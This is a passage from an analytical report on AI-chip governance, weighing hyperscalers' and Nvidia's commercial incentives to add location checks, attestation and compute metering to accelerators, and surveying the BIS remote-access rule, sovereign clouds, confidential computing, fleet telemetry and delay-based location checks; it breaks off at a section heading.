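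A Chinese retailer that advertises on Instagram has little reason to care whether Meta's MTIA chips can prove their location, because it wants to reach American shoppers and has few substitutes for Meta. The danger to Meta's revenue from such retailers is that Beijing could retaliate by pressuring advertisers or sellers to punish Meta. That would also hurt Chinese exporters, so Beijing would probably want a stronger reason than a location check inside Meta's own data centers.

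The premise that hyperscalers have little at stake in China is therefore roughly right for accelerators, which matter more for L, but it doesn't hold for Meta's total revenue.

### Computing power rented to Chinese companies abroad

A Chinese company can also rent accelerators in a third country. For years, US export rules placed few restrictions on this business. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing power was a service outside those rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

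That changed in November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, issued a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Access through an intermediary also counts.

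The threshold is low for a company that trains large AI models. Total processing performance is, roughly, a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. From Google's figures for a full pod, one Ironwood chip performs about 4,610 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 36,900. A Chinese tenant would therefore pass the threshold with about 325 chips:

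12,000,000 ÷ 36,900 ≈ 325

That is less than 4% of a 9,216-chip pod. A small Chinese software company could stay below the threshold, but a serious AI developer could not.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data center starts to provide the restricted access, its owner or operator must get authorization. Data centers that already provide it have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Qazinform's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI chips*. The article also mentions an exemption for computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media platforms.

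It is unclear how much the four hyperscalers earn from Chinese tenants outside China, or whether any of those tenants use in-house accelerators. Before the November rule, a meter on a Chinese tenant's chips could only deter that tenant. Now a cloud company may have to show that a tenant stays below the threshold, or that it qualifies for the exemption by using the chips only to recommend products. A signed meter reading could help show that a tenant is below the threshold, so a verification feature might protect some Chinese revenue. It would help less with the exemption, because a total of operations doesn't reveal what the operations were for.

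The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying recipients with US headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. A hyperscaler that ships its own accelerators to its own data center in Singapore may thus avoid the new licence by filing reports, which would leave it with less to gain from a location check.

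### Distrust outside China

The restrictions on China do not apply to customers in Europe, the Gulf and India, many of whom are large cloud buyers. These customers worry about depending on American companies, because the US government could order a company to hand over their data or stop serving them.

The worry about data has a legal basis in the 2018 CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that an American provider controls even when the provider stores it abroad. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked a senior lawyer at Microsoft France whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

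Two episodes in 2025 made the danger of a cutoff more concrete. In May, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. In July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European rather than American sanctions. It restored them after Nayara went to court. An Indian company could still conclude that a foreign supplier may cut off its software because of a decision made abroad.

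Gulf states are building national AI industries on American chips that need American export licences, so they have the further concern that Washington can slow those projects by not approving the next shipment.

The cloud companies have responded with "sovereign clouds", which promise customers that their data, and often the people who run the machines, will stay under local control. These offers differ in how much local control they provide.

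- Amazon has built a European cloud, separate from its other regions, that starts in the German state of Brandenburg and relies on staff who live in the European Union.
- In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's cloud technology, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which does the same with Microsoft's.
- In Abu Dhabi, Microsoft works with the local company Core42 on a sovereign cloud for the government.
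- Google also sells a version of its cloud that runs without any connection to Google.

A verification feature could undermine these offers. Foreign customers may care more about who receives a chip's reports than about what the reports contain. Thales, for example, can hardly assure a French ministry that its computing is under French control if the chips regularly report to the US Commerce Department. The ministry could more easily accept reports that went to a French authority or stayed in the building until an inspector arrived.

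Some sovereign clouds will not contain in-house accelerators, and it is unclear how many do. But a government that read about tracking in TPUs might not distinguish between a Google accelerator and an ordinary Google server. Distrust could then spread from a small part of Google's business to the rest. This is one reason to compare the cost of a feature with a hyperscaler's cloud revenue as well as its chip sales.

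Nvidia also has revenue at risk with foreign governments, though its filing doesn't show how much. Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China account for only $1.3 billion of the July quarter's revenue, because most foreign buyers get their chips through American or Taiwanese companies. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that Nvidia's "sovereign AI" revenue, which comes from countries building their own AI capacity, more than tripled in the October quarter. As China's share has shrunk, these customers have come to make up more of the revenue Nvidia could lose.

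### Reporting and disabling

Foreign customers have much less to fear from a feature that only reports than from a licence function that can stop the chip. A report gives away limited information. For example, a location check based on message delays does not reveal a chip's exact position, as Transformer notes, and does not expose the data on it. A German hospital that owns accelerators in Frankfurt loses little if Washington learns that they are in western Germany, but it has to plan for a shutdown if Washington can turn them off.

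Some invented figures illustrate how large the gap could be. Suppose a European bank pays $200 million for 8,000 accelerators at $25,000 each, and that a forced shutdown would cost it $500 million. If a disabling function raises the chance of a shutdown by half a percentage point a year, the expected cost is

0.005 × $500 million = $2.5 million a year

Over five years that comes to $12.5 million, or about 6% of the purchase price. A feature that costs $50 per chip would add 0.2%. The bank might demand a discount about thirty times the cost of the feature, and a cautious bank would ask for more.

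Customers who rent chips have less to lose from a function that can disable them, because the cloud company can already close a customer's account. Such functions would therefore hurt Nvidia's chip sales and Google's sales of TPU systems more than ordinary cloud rentals.

Reporting and disabling are not completely separate, however. A government could respond to a report by imposing sanctions or forbidding repairs, and the designer could later add a disabling function through a firmware update. Foreign customers therefore have some reason to treat a location check as the first step toward a kill switch. A simple assurance from Nvidia did not settle the matter in Beijing, but a designer could go further by building the chip so that no update can add a disabling function and by letting outsiders inspect the design.

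### An illustrative comparison

The following example compares lost sales with the cost of a feature. The percentages of sales lost, the price of the feature and the number of chips are assumptions.

At $7.9 billion a quarter, Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China would be $31.6 billion a year. If a verification feature drove away 10% of this revenue, Nvidia would lose about $3.2 billion a year. If the feature cost $50 per chip and Nvidia put it on 6 million chips a year, the hardware would cost $0.3 billion a year.

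For Google, the comparison uses revenue from the whole cloud business. Reuters reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the September quarter. At that quarter's pace, it comes to about $123 billion a year. If foreign distrust drove away 1% of this revenue, Google would lose about $1.2 billion a year.

| | Nvidia: customers headquartered in China | Google Cloud: all customers |
|---|---|---|
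| Annualized revenue | $31.6 billion | $123 billion |
| Assumed loss | 10% | 1% |
| Lost revenue | $3.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Profit margin applied | 75% (gross) | 35% (operating) |
| Lost profit, if nobody replaces the customers | $2.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Cost of a $50 feature on 6 million chips | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |

The lost revenue in the table overstates L, because Nvidia avoids the cost of making a chip when it loses the sale. Its gross profit in the July quarter was 75% of revenue, so $3.2 billion in lost revenue becomes $2.4 billion in lost gross profit. The 35% margin for Google Cloud is TD Cowen's estimate. It measures something different from Nvidia's margin and is probably too low for this purpose. Google still bears nearly the full cost of owning a data center after a tenant leaves, so its lost profit could be much closer to the full $1.2 billion until someone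 else rents the machines.

Other customers may buy the refused products, though. Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that demand far exceeded supply, according to CBS News' *Nvidia records strong growth in first earnings report without Jensen Huang*. If Nvidia could resell 90% of the refused products at the same price, its lost profit would fall from $2.4 billion to $0.24 billion, slightly less than the hardware cost of the feature. The lost profit would equal the hardware cost if Nvidia resold about 87%. In a year with spare supply, Nvidia might resell only half, and distrust would then cost it four times as much as the hardware.

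Google can also rent refused capacity to someone else, and its small business in China spares it most of the loss that Nvidia risks there. But at a 35% margin, losing only 0.7% of cloud revenue would match the $0.3 billion cost of the feature, and foreign governments and banks outside China could cause a loss of that size on their own. Google therefore still has to persuade customers in Paris, Abu Dhabi and Mumbai that a chip that reports on itself will not be used against them.

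## Attestation in the companies' data centers

Many customers who distrust American control over a chip want proof that the cloud company cannot read the data the chip is processing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell such proof, and Meta offers a form of it to WhatsApp users. The proof depends on attestation, a signed statement about a machine's identity and software. An export authority or an inspector would also want this statement.

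Attestation statements often cover only part of an AI server. The host is an ordinary computer inside the server that receives data, loads programs and sends work to the accelerators. If the host proves which program it has loaded, a verifier knows where the work came from, but not which accelerators did it or what firmware they were running. If each host in a full Ironwood pod of 9,216 TPUs served four TPUs, the pod would have 2,304 hosts. A verifier could collect a valid statement from every host and still have no direct evidence about any TPU.

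### Why customers pay for confidential computing

Cloud companies encrypt data on disks and networks, but a processor normally has to work on decrypted data, as Business Standard's *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* explains. Someone who controls the host could copy that data from memory while the processor is using it. Confidential computing prevents this by encrypting or isolating the memory so that even the software managing the host cannot read it. A customer can keep its data encrypted and release the key only after an attestation check shows that the protection is on.

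*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) gives several customers' reasons for buying confidential computing from Google Cloud. Vertebrae, whose product processes confidential work discussions, needs a hardware-signed statement that both the host processor and the graphics processor (GPU) are protected. Symphony, which serves financial institutions, said it could not have moved its more cautious customers to a cloud service without confidential computing. As testimonials in a Google announcement, these show why some customers buy the protection, but not how many do or how much extra they pay. A weightier example is Apple, which is extending Private Cloud Compute, its system for handling AI requests too large for Apple devices, to Google's data centers.

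Another secret AI developers have to protect is their models' weights, the internal numbers that training produces. Anyone who copied Anthropic's weights from a Google or Amazon server could run its models without paying for the training. OpenAI argued in 2024 that accelerators should be able to prove their identity and integrity, so that weights could stay encrypted until they reached an approved chip. Leading AI developers and trading firms, which both have secrets they want to keep from Google, are among the nearly 100 TPU customers that Vahdat (2026) reports in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*.

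Some customers do not want Google to check the attestation either. Since June 2026, Google has let users of Confidential Space, its service for analyzing data jointly without revealing it to the other participants, choose Intel to check the machine instead, according to Lugani and Narjala. The security firm NCC Group (2025) had reviewed this arrangement and concluded that it removed the need for implicit trust in Google. This shows that a cloud company will let an outsider check its machines if customer demand is strong enough.

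All the accelerators in Google's June announcement came from Nvidia. Apple's system on Google Cloud also uses Nvidia GPUs, along with Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google's customers got Nvidia accelerators for confidential computing before they got Google's own.

### Google's Titan chip and Titanium

On a Google server, the checks start with Titan, a small tamper-resistant chip. According to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024), Titan sits between the memory that holds the startup software and the processors that run it. When the server starts, Titan checks the digital signature on every startup component, and a machine that fails cannot join Google's production network. Titan also gives the machine a cryptographic identity and blocks software versions that Google has withdrawn, which prevents an attacker from reinstalling old firmware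 that has a genuine signature but a known flaw.

Because Titan is outside the processor, an attacker with access to the circuit board could tamper with the wires between the two and feed the processor different firmware from the version Titan checked. Google therefore also uses Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust inside the processor package. Caliptra measures the firmware and signs the result with a key unique to that chip. Google Cloud says Caliptra helps protect the firmware of chips including CPUs (general-purpose processors), GPUs and TPUs, but it is unclear which TPU generations contain it.

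Google calls its wider set of security hardware Titanium. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), it extended Titanium to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, because its own service for processing sensitive requests from phones needed the protection. Google made this investment without a government having to ask for it, and a verifier could benefit from it. But Google designed the system to protect users' data, and only Google's own systems needed to read its attestation evidence.

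### Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute runs Google's Gemini models on requests that may contain encrypted messages, sound from a user's surroundings or the contents of a phone's screen. The servers that receive and route these requests use AMD processors, which can isolate a program from its host and sign a report on that program. Anyone with AMD's certificates can check the report. The model runs on what Google calls a hardened TPU platform. Google claims this platform gives protection comparable to that of an isolated area on an ordinary processor. For example, nobody can open a command line on it, even in an emergency.

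The outside review by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, traces who checks what.

1. The phone encrypts its request for a public key that Google has built into the phone's software. A Google system called Keystore holds the matching secret key.
2. The receiving server obtains a signed report on its software from its AMD processor and sends it to Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network.
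3. Borg Prime checks the report and, if it approves the software, gives the server a signed token that expires after a while.
4. Keystore decrypts data for the server only if the server presents a valid token.
5. The servers further along the route obtain tokens of their own, and each pair of servers checks the other's token before exchanging data.

Titan supplies the evidence for the machines that hold the TPUs. Google describes a check that runs from the first piece of changeable software up to the operating system, using keys bound to Titan at the factory. Google compares the evidence with its own reference values and gives the machine a working key if they match. It is unclear whether the TPU also signs a statement about its own firmware. If only Titan signs, the evidence identifies the machine that holds the TPU, and Google's word is the only assurance about the TPU itself.

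The phone checks that the server it contacts can use the right key, but does not examine the TPU's evidence. It relies on Google to have given the key only to approved machines. Google also publishes a hash of each server program in a public ledger before the program handles any requests. An auditor who has inspected a program can confirm that its hash is in the ledger, but needs further evidence to know that a particular machine is running that program. As of November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release.

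Anderson and colleagues of NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review. They examined the system's architecture, including how the TPU platform fits into it, but not AMD's platform or the code of the protocol that links Google's servers. They found that an attacker who compared the timing of messages might, under some conditions, identify a user, but they rated the flaw's exploitability as low. They concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue employee, though Google as an organization could still expose their data. That protection may be enough for a phone owner but probably not for a foreign government.

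### What the TPU 8tx offers customers

Google is bringing similar protection to paying customers with the TPU 8tx. AMD, which supplies the host processor, describes the 8tx as the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing.

The host keeps a customer's data encrypted in its memory. An accelerator normally reads and writes parts of that memory directly, because passing everything through the host processor would be slow. The 8tx therefore checks each accelerator before granting it that access. Customers' prompts and model weights stay encrypted on their way to the TPU. AMD promises hardware isolation while the TPU works on them, but this does not necessarily mean that the TPU's own memory is encrypted.

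It is unclear whether customers will be able to obtain the evidence from this check on the accelerator. Google Cloud's product page for the system does not mention attestation. In mid-November, TechRadar reported that Google had not published key details of the system's security. Google's documentation at the time still ruled out attaching TPUs to its Confidential VMs, the protected virtual machines its customers use for confidential computing.

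Whether a customer can give a verifier evidence about an accelerator depends largely on where the accelerator is checked. Under an industry standard called TDISP, a protected virtual machine requests an accelerator's certificate and firmware measurements and checks them before admitting it. If the 8tx works this way, the evidence would pass through software that the customer controls, and the customer could give a copy to a verifier. If Google's firmware carries out the check and reports only that the accelerator passed, the customer could forward only Google's assurance.

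The signer of the host's statement also varies, depending on the version of AMD's memory protection, SEV. In SEV-SNP, which Private AI Compute uses, the AMD processor signs the statement. With the original SEV on Google Cloud, the statement comes from a virtual security chip that Google runs. An outsider who trusts AMD more than Google would much prefer SEV-SNP, but it is unclear which version 8tx customers will get.

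Google has a commercial reason to be more open about the 8tx than it was about Private AI Compute. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI infrastructure at Google Cloud, said some customers will be able to install the 8tx in their own data centers, according to TechRadar. He argued that the technology makes it harder for whoever physically runs the machines to reach sensitive data, even in somebody else's building. A developer that put its weights on a TPU in another company's data center would want proof that the chip was genuine and the protection was on. It would be remotely checking a chip that somebody else controls, as an export authority or inspector would have to. This makes the 8tx the most promising of Google's systems for a verifier, provided the evidence leaves the server.

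### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon's cloud servers rely on Nitro, a set of cards and chips that handle storage, networking and security separately from the main processor. The Nitro hardware checks the server's firmware before the main processor starts and blocks unauthorized firmware changes. Amazon says none of its employees can log in to these servers. NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and found no gap that would undermine Amazon's security claims.

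A customer can reserve an isolated part of a rented server, called a Nitro Enclave, and request an attestation document for it. The document contains the values of several registers, which are small stores that software can add to but not overwrite. A register starts at zero. Each time the system measures something, it updates the register according to the rule

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(p))

Here p is the program or file that the system is measuring, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Since each value depends on all the earlier ones, the final value identifies the whole sequence. A malicious program that loaded second could not hide by resetting the register, because it would need an input that turned the current value into the approved one, and no known method can find one in a reasonable time.

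The registers identify the enclave's software image, its operating system kernel and its application, among other things. Nitro signs the document with a key whose certificate leads back to a root certificate that Amazon publishes. Anyone with that root certificate can check the signature without Amazon's help. This makes Nitro's evidence easier for outsiders to use than Private AI Compute's, which Google's internal systems check. Customers often use the document with Amazon's key service, which decrypts their data only if the registers hold the values they specified.

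A Nitro Enclave cannot access an accelerator. It can protect the key to a set of model weights, but the weights have to leave the enclave before a Trainium chip can use them. The enclave's attestation document therefore does not cover anything that happens on Trainium.

In 2025, Amazon extended attestation from enclaves to entire rented servers, and it promotes the feature for servers with and without AI chips. A virtual security chip called NitroTPM records the startup software in registers, and Nitro signs the register values. A Trainium2 server has 16 accelerators, so one signed document could identify the operating system and drivers that control all 16. This is useful evidence about the host, but it doesn't show that the accelerators are genuine or identify their firmware.

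Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to extend encryption to the accelerator with Trainium2. Customers could then send data that only the chip and their own protected software could read. To do this safely, the software on the host must be able to recognize a genuine chip, so Amazon may already have part of what a verifier needs. It is unclear whether the company has completed the plan, or whether a customer can obtain a statement signed by the Trainium chip.

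In its own data centers, Amazon controls the Nitro hardware and physical access to the machines. If it starts selling Trainium to outside data centers in late 2027, model developers who use the chips there will have more reason to ask for attestation from the chip itself.

### Microsoft's Azure Attestation and Maia

Microsoft's attestation service divides the work differently. On an Azure server with confidential computing, an Intel or AMD processor signs the evidence about the protected software. The customer sends this evidence to Azure Attestation, which checks the signature, compares the evidence with a policy the customer wrote, and returns a token signed by Microsoft. Another service, such as one that holds encryption keys, can accept the token without having to process the original evidence. A customer that doesn't want to rely on Microsoft's check can examine the evidence on its own,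 though that takes more expertise.

Since 2024, Azure has also rented out protected virtual machines with Nvidia's H100 GPU. The AMD host signs a statement about the virtual machine, and the GPU signs a separate statement about its identity and firmware, which customers can check with Nvidia's tools. Customers can thus verify both the virtual machine and the GPU with signatures from AMD and Nvidia, neither of which runs the data center.

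Microsoft has given much less information about its own accelerators. It said that the network linking chips of its first accelerator, Maia 100, could encrypt the data passing between them, and recommended this for confidential computing. This encryption protects data from someone who taps the cables, but an outsider cannot use it to identify the chips at either end. When Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026, it promised chip-level and rack-level security and diagnostics through Azure's management software. It is unclear what root of trust Maia 200 has, whether the chip can sign a statement, or whether Azure Attestation could check one.

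One likely reason is that Maia still has few outside users to convince, so Microsoft can manage with internal checks. If Anthropic rented Maia chips, its model weights would sit on hardware run by a competitor's closest partner, and it could make attestation a condition of the deal.

### Meta's Private Processing and MTIA

Meta does not sell confidential computing, but it needs it for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta promises that it cannot read WhatsApp messages, which are encrypted, and summarizing them with AI on an ordinary Meta server would break that promise. In 2025 Meta therefore introduced Private Processing, which works much like Google's Private AI Compute. Before sending any messages, the phone checks an attestation from Meta's server and compares the server's software with a list of approved hashes in a ledger run by an outside company. NCC Group's *Reports* lists a 2025 review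 of the message summarization service.

AMD processors isolate the host's software, and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode run the model. None of this evidence comes from Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta's engineers therefore know how to run attestation on a large service, but they gained that experience on hardware from other companies.

It is unclear what root of trust MTIA has. Meta very likely has some way to check the firmware on its hundreds of thousands of chips, to protect them from attackers and faulty updates. But it has no outside tenants on MTIA and little reason to publish the method. If Meta moved Private Processing to MTIA to save money, it would need to give WhatsApp users evidence similar to what the AMD and Nvidia chips now provide. That would give Meta a stronger reason to build attestation into MTIA than renting out chips does today.

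### What a verifier would still lack

A verifier would need five kinds of evidence about an in-house accelerator. In the table below, "empty" means that none of the systems described above provides that evidence for the chip, and "unclear" means that there is too little public documentation to tell.

| Evidence | Google: TPU | Amazon: Trainium | Microsoft: Maia | Meta: MTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
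| Chip identity | Titan identifies the host; the 8tx system checks the TPU, but outside access is unclear | Nitro identifies the host; unclear for the chip | Unclear | Unclear |
| Firmware state | Google checks the host internally; unclear for the TPU | Nitro checks the host; unclear for the chip | Unclear | Unclear |
| Workload identity | Google checks Private AI Compute programs and publishes their hashes | Hash of the startup software on the host; nothing from the chip | Empty | Empty (WhatsApp's system uses AMD and Nvidia) |
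| Amount of computation | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Location | Empty | Empty for the chip; certificates for enclaves name a region | Empty | Empty |

Even the filled cells in the workload row are less useful than they look, because a hash identifies a program, and many AI programs are general tools that load a model and data from somewhere else. A training program would have the same hash whether it produced a small model for sorting email or a large one that an international agreement forbids. The measurement could distinguish the two only if it included the settings, such as the size of the model, and perhaps the data. Customers who buy confidential computing to hide this information would object, although a hash of the settings reveals less than the settings themselves.

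The amount of computation is missing for all four companies because attestation describes a machine at one moment. The total also depends on how fast each chip works and for how long:

total operations = sum over all chips of (operations per second × seconds in use)

Attestation could still set an upper limit on how much computation a company can do. A full Ironwood pod running at peak speed would need 27 days to reach 10^26 operations, or roughly 250,000 chip-days. A company that proved it had only 1,000 of these chips would need at least 250 days, and a verifier could be sure of this without metering any of them. But the company would also have to prove that it had no other chips.

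Amazon's certificates for Nitro Enclaves include the name of a cloud region, and Google's tokens for Confidential Space include the name of a zone. Each company takes this location from its own records. If somebody moved a server to another country and the records did not change, the signature would still be valid but the location would be wrong. An outside verifier would have to measure the location separately or find out how accurate the records are.

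## Tracking where chips are and what they do

To run their businesses, Amazon and Google record where their servers are, which have failed, which are free, how much power they draw and whom to bill. This fleet telemetry overlaps a good deal with what a verifier would want to know.

### What it takes to run a fleet

*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) is Google's most detailed public account of its inventory, though it is a few years old. It describes the software that has run the TPU v4 since 2020. A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips in 64 racks, with 16 machines in each rack and four chips in each machine. A database describes the racks, machines, chips and cables, and the other software treats it as the correct record. A program on every machine checks the cables and links against the database and monitors the chips for faults. Before each job, the machines run a small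 sample workload. The chips then scan their neighbors to confirm that they form the network the user asked for.

If somebody removed a chip, these checks would soon show that it was missing. But machines also drop out when they fail. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of a pod's machines fail on an average day. A pod has 1,024 machines, so about 0.8 fail each day, or 300 a year. A verifier alerted to every absent machine would spend most of their time investigating repairs, and would need the repair records as well as the inventory.

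An inventory doesn't show how much work the chips do. For that, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, presented at a 2026 conference, describe a measure that Google uses for its own TPU workloads. They call it ML Productivity Goodput (MPG), and it is the product of three fractions:

MPG = SG × RG × PG

- SG, scheduling goodput, is the share of the fleet's capacity during which jobs have all the chips they need at the same time.
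- RG, runtime goodput, is the share of that time that produces saved progress. Work that a crash destroys before the next save does not count.
- PG, program goodput, is the time a program would take at the chips' peak speed, divided by the time it actually takes.

Google's scheduling goodput is above 95% for jobs of every size. If the other two fractions were 90% and 47% (invented for this example), MPG would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.47, or about 40%. To calculate program goodput, Google already estimates internally how many mathematical operations each program contains before the compiler optimizes it, which is very close to what a regulator would want a meter to measure.

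Meta has published more about faults and power. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's deployment of its MTIA 2i chip. In a sample of 1,700 servers, 24% had memory errors. Meta looked for a way to tolerate the errors, but its product teams feared losing advertising revenue, so it turned on error correction, which reduced the chips' throughput by 10–15%. A location check that ran a few times a day should reduce throughput far less. Meta will evidently accept a protective function that slows its chips this much when its own revenue depends on it. That protected revenue is the operating benefit (B_op) in the inequality above.

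Meta can also change its chips' firmware quickly. It released 23 firmware updates across the MTIA fleet in 2024, compared with one or two a year for GPUs from other companies. A typical release takes 18 days to reach every machine, but an emergency release can take three hours. Meta could therefore add a meter to MTIA much sooner than to a GPU it had bought, if the meter needed no new circuits. Such frequent updates would make work harder for a verifier who checks firmware against a list of approved hashes, because a new version would need approval about every 16 days.

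Companies that buy their chips monitor them too. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the Chinese company isolates faulty machines in jobs that use about 10,000 GPUs. Operators have reason to be careful about adding monitoring, though, because ByteDance's engineers traced one slowdown to a diagnostic tool that had accidentally removed a setting that kept the GPUs' clock speed constant.

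### Checking whether chips calculate correctly

A faulty accelerator can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and an operator has to check the computation itself to catch it. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two.

Two years later, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, Google, 2025) described a faster way to find faulty chips. The training run used several pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, spread over more than one data center. When a training step produced suspicious values, the system immediately repeated it and compared checksums (short numbers computed from each chip's results) to find the chip at fault. This usually took a few minutes, whereas earlier runs could lose many hours. Google repeated 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of those repeats, or about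 one step in 6,700 overall, revealed a real hardware error.

A verifier could use the same method to test a developer's account of a training run. The verifier would need the program, the data and a saved copy of the model, and could then rerun a few steps to see whether the results matched. A single mismatch would not prove that the developer had lied, because a faulty chip could also have caused it.

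Such faults are hard to catch in advance. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, a study from Harvard and Amazon, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests with 15 healthy ones and trained identical models on each pair. In one of the experiments, three of the 15 faulty machines made no errors. Within a single training step, the errors never changed the model's update by more than about 5%. Over many steps, though, the models drifted from those trained on healthy machines, and on some machines their performance suddenly collapsed during later training.

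More recent work suggests that simple alarms will miss some faults. *TrainSDC* (2026), which studies how errors spread through training, points out that a large error can fade while another leaves lasting damage. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) studied GPU faults in more than three million hours of simulator time and found that single-bit errors, the simplest kind to imitate in a test, were a minority. Operators may therefore want to inspect more of the intermediate results.

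Google could test its machines during the Gemini run because it was both the operator and the user. A cloud company usually can't test a machine while a customer is using it. The company in Ma and colleagues' study tests its machines before a customer gets them and after the customer returns them, so during a training run that lasts months, a machine can develop a fault long before the next test.

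### Inventory records and signal delays

Google also reportedly tracks the locations of its in-house AI chips and other chips in its data centers for security purposes. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) attributes this to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of Google's operations. Google did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

The claim is easy to believe, given the database that Zu and colleagues describe. It is unclear whether Google relies on that kind of record, on signals from the chips, or on both. If it relies only on its own database, the report can prove that Google can manage an inventory, but not that it could find a chip that someone is trying to hide.

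A location check based on signal delay is meant for that harder case. It relies on the fact that light in a glass fiber covers only about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a signed reply t milliseconds after sending its challenge, and the chip needs s milliseconds to sign, the chip can be no further away than

d_max = 200 km × (t − s) / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 3 milliseconds and the chip needs 1 millisecond to sign it, the chip is within 200 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds plus the signing time. The check rules out Shenzhen, but not the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the water from Singapore.

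Someone who holds a smuggled chip can delay its reply to make it look further away, but cannot speed up the signal to make it look closer. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance, so an honest owner's chip in Singapore could fail the check if the network is congested. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, told Reuters that the method would give a general, country-level location. He still thought it would help export officials separate chips that are very likely not smuggled from those worth investigating.

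A smuggler can get around a location check that relies on the speed of light. They could extract the chip's secret key and put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then respond in the chip's place. They could also pass the check and move the chip the next day, or disconnect it. The verifier therefore needs a key that is very hard to extract, servers close to every permitted site, repeated checks, and a rule for chips that stop responding.

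A hyperscaler can do without most of this in its own data center, because it controls the building, the network and the machines and has no reason to deceive itself. It does have to worry about theft, including by employees, but a few thieves can rarely falsify the inventory, the network records and the repair log all at once.

A pod's internal network could also save a verifier from having to locate every chip separately. Zu and colleagues explain that Google's software measures the round-trip signal time on the links between TPU v4 chips to set the size of the links' buffers. If a verifier had located one chip, short delays on the links could in principle show that the other 4,095 chips in the pod were nearby. But the verifier would need some way to check the measurements, since Google's own software makes them.

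### Metering one pod for a month

A meter has to turn chip time into a number of operations. If a full Ironwood pod runs for 30 days at 40% of its peak speed, which Google's *Ironwood* gives as 42.5 exaFLOP/s (42.5 × 10^18 operations per second), it performs

42.5 × 10^18 × 0.40 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it places extra duties on the developers of such models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their threshold for frontier models at 10^26 operations. The pod's monthly total is more than four times the European threshold and less than half the states' threshold.

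The peak speed of 42.5 exaFLOP/s applies to 8-bit numbers, but developers often train with 16-bit numbers because they are more precise. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists half that speed for 16-bit numbers. The same month would then yield only 2.2 × 10^25 operations.

| Threshold | Operations | Time for one pod at 40%, 8-bit | Time for one pod at 40%, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | 7 days | 14 days |
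| California and New York | 10^26 | 68 days | 136 days |

A meter must therefore record the number format, the time and how hard the chips work. The duty cycle, a simpler measure, shows only whether a chip is in use, and Wongpanich and colleagues warn that a chip can have a high duty cycle while doing redundant work. A pod in use for the whole month could have performed up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but a regulator who had only the duty cycle could not tell whether the pod had passed the American threshold.

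Repeated work causes a smaller error. About 4.5% of the steps in the run that *Gemini 2.5* describes were repeats or returns to an earlier saved copy. In the example, a meter would count about 2 × 10^24 operations that added nothing to the finished model. Google's MPG instead undercounts, because it leaves out work lost before the next save.

Electricity use offers a rough check on what an operator declares. A full Ironwood pod draws about 10 megawatts, according to ServeTheHome (2025), which adds up to 7.2 gigawatt-hours over 30 days. If a site declared one pod but its AI servers drew 30 megawatts, the operator would need to explain the difference. But the power a company plans for can differ widely from the power its chips use. After six months of measurements, Meta cut the power budget for its MTIA 2i racks by nearly 40%. A verifier who estimated the number of racks by dividing a site's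 power supply by the original budget could have missed nearly two in every five.

### Training, inference and many small runs

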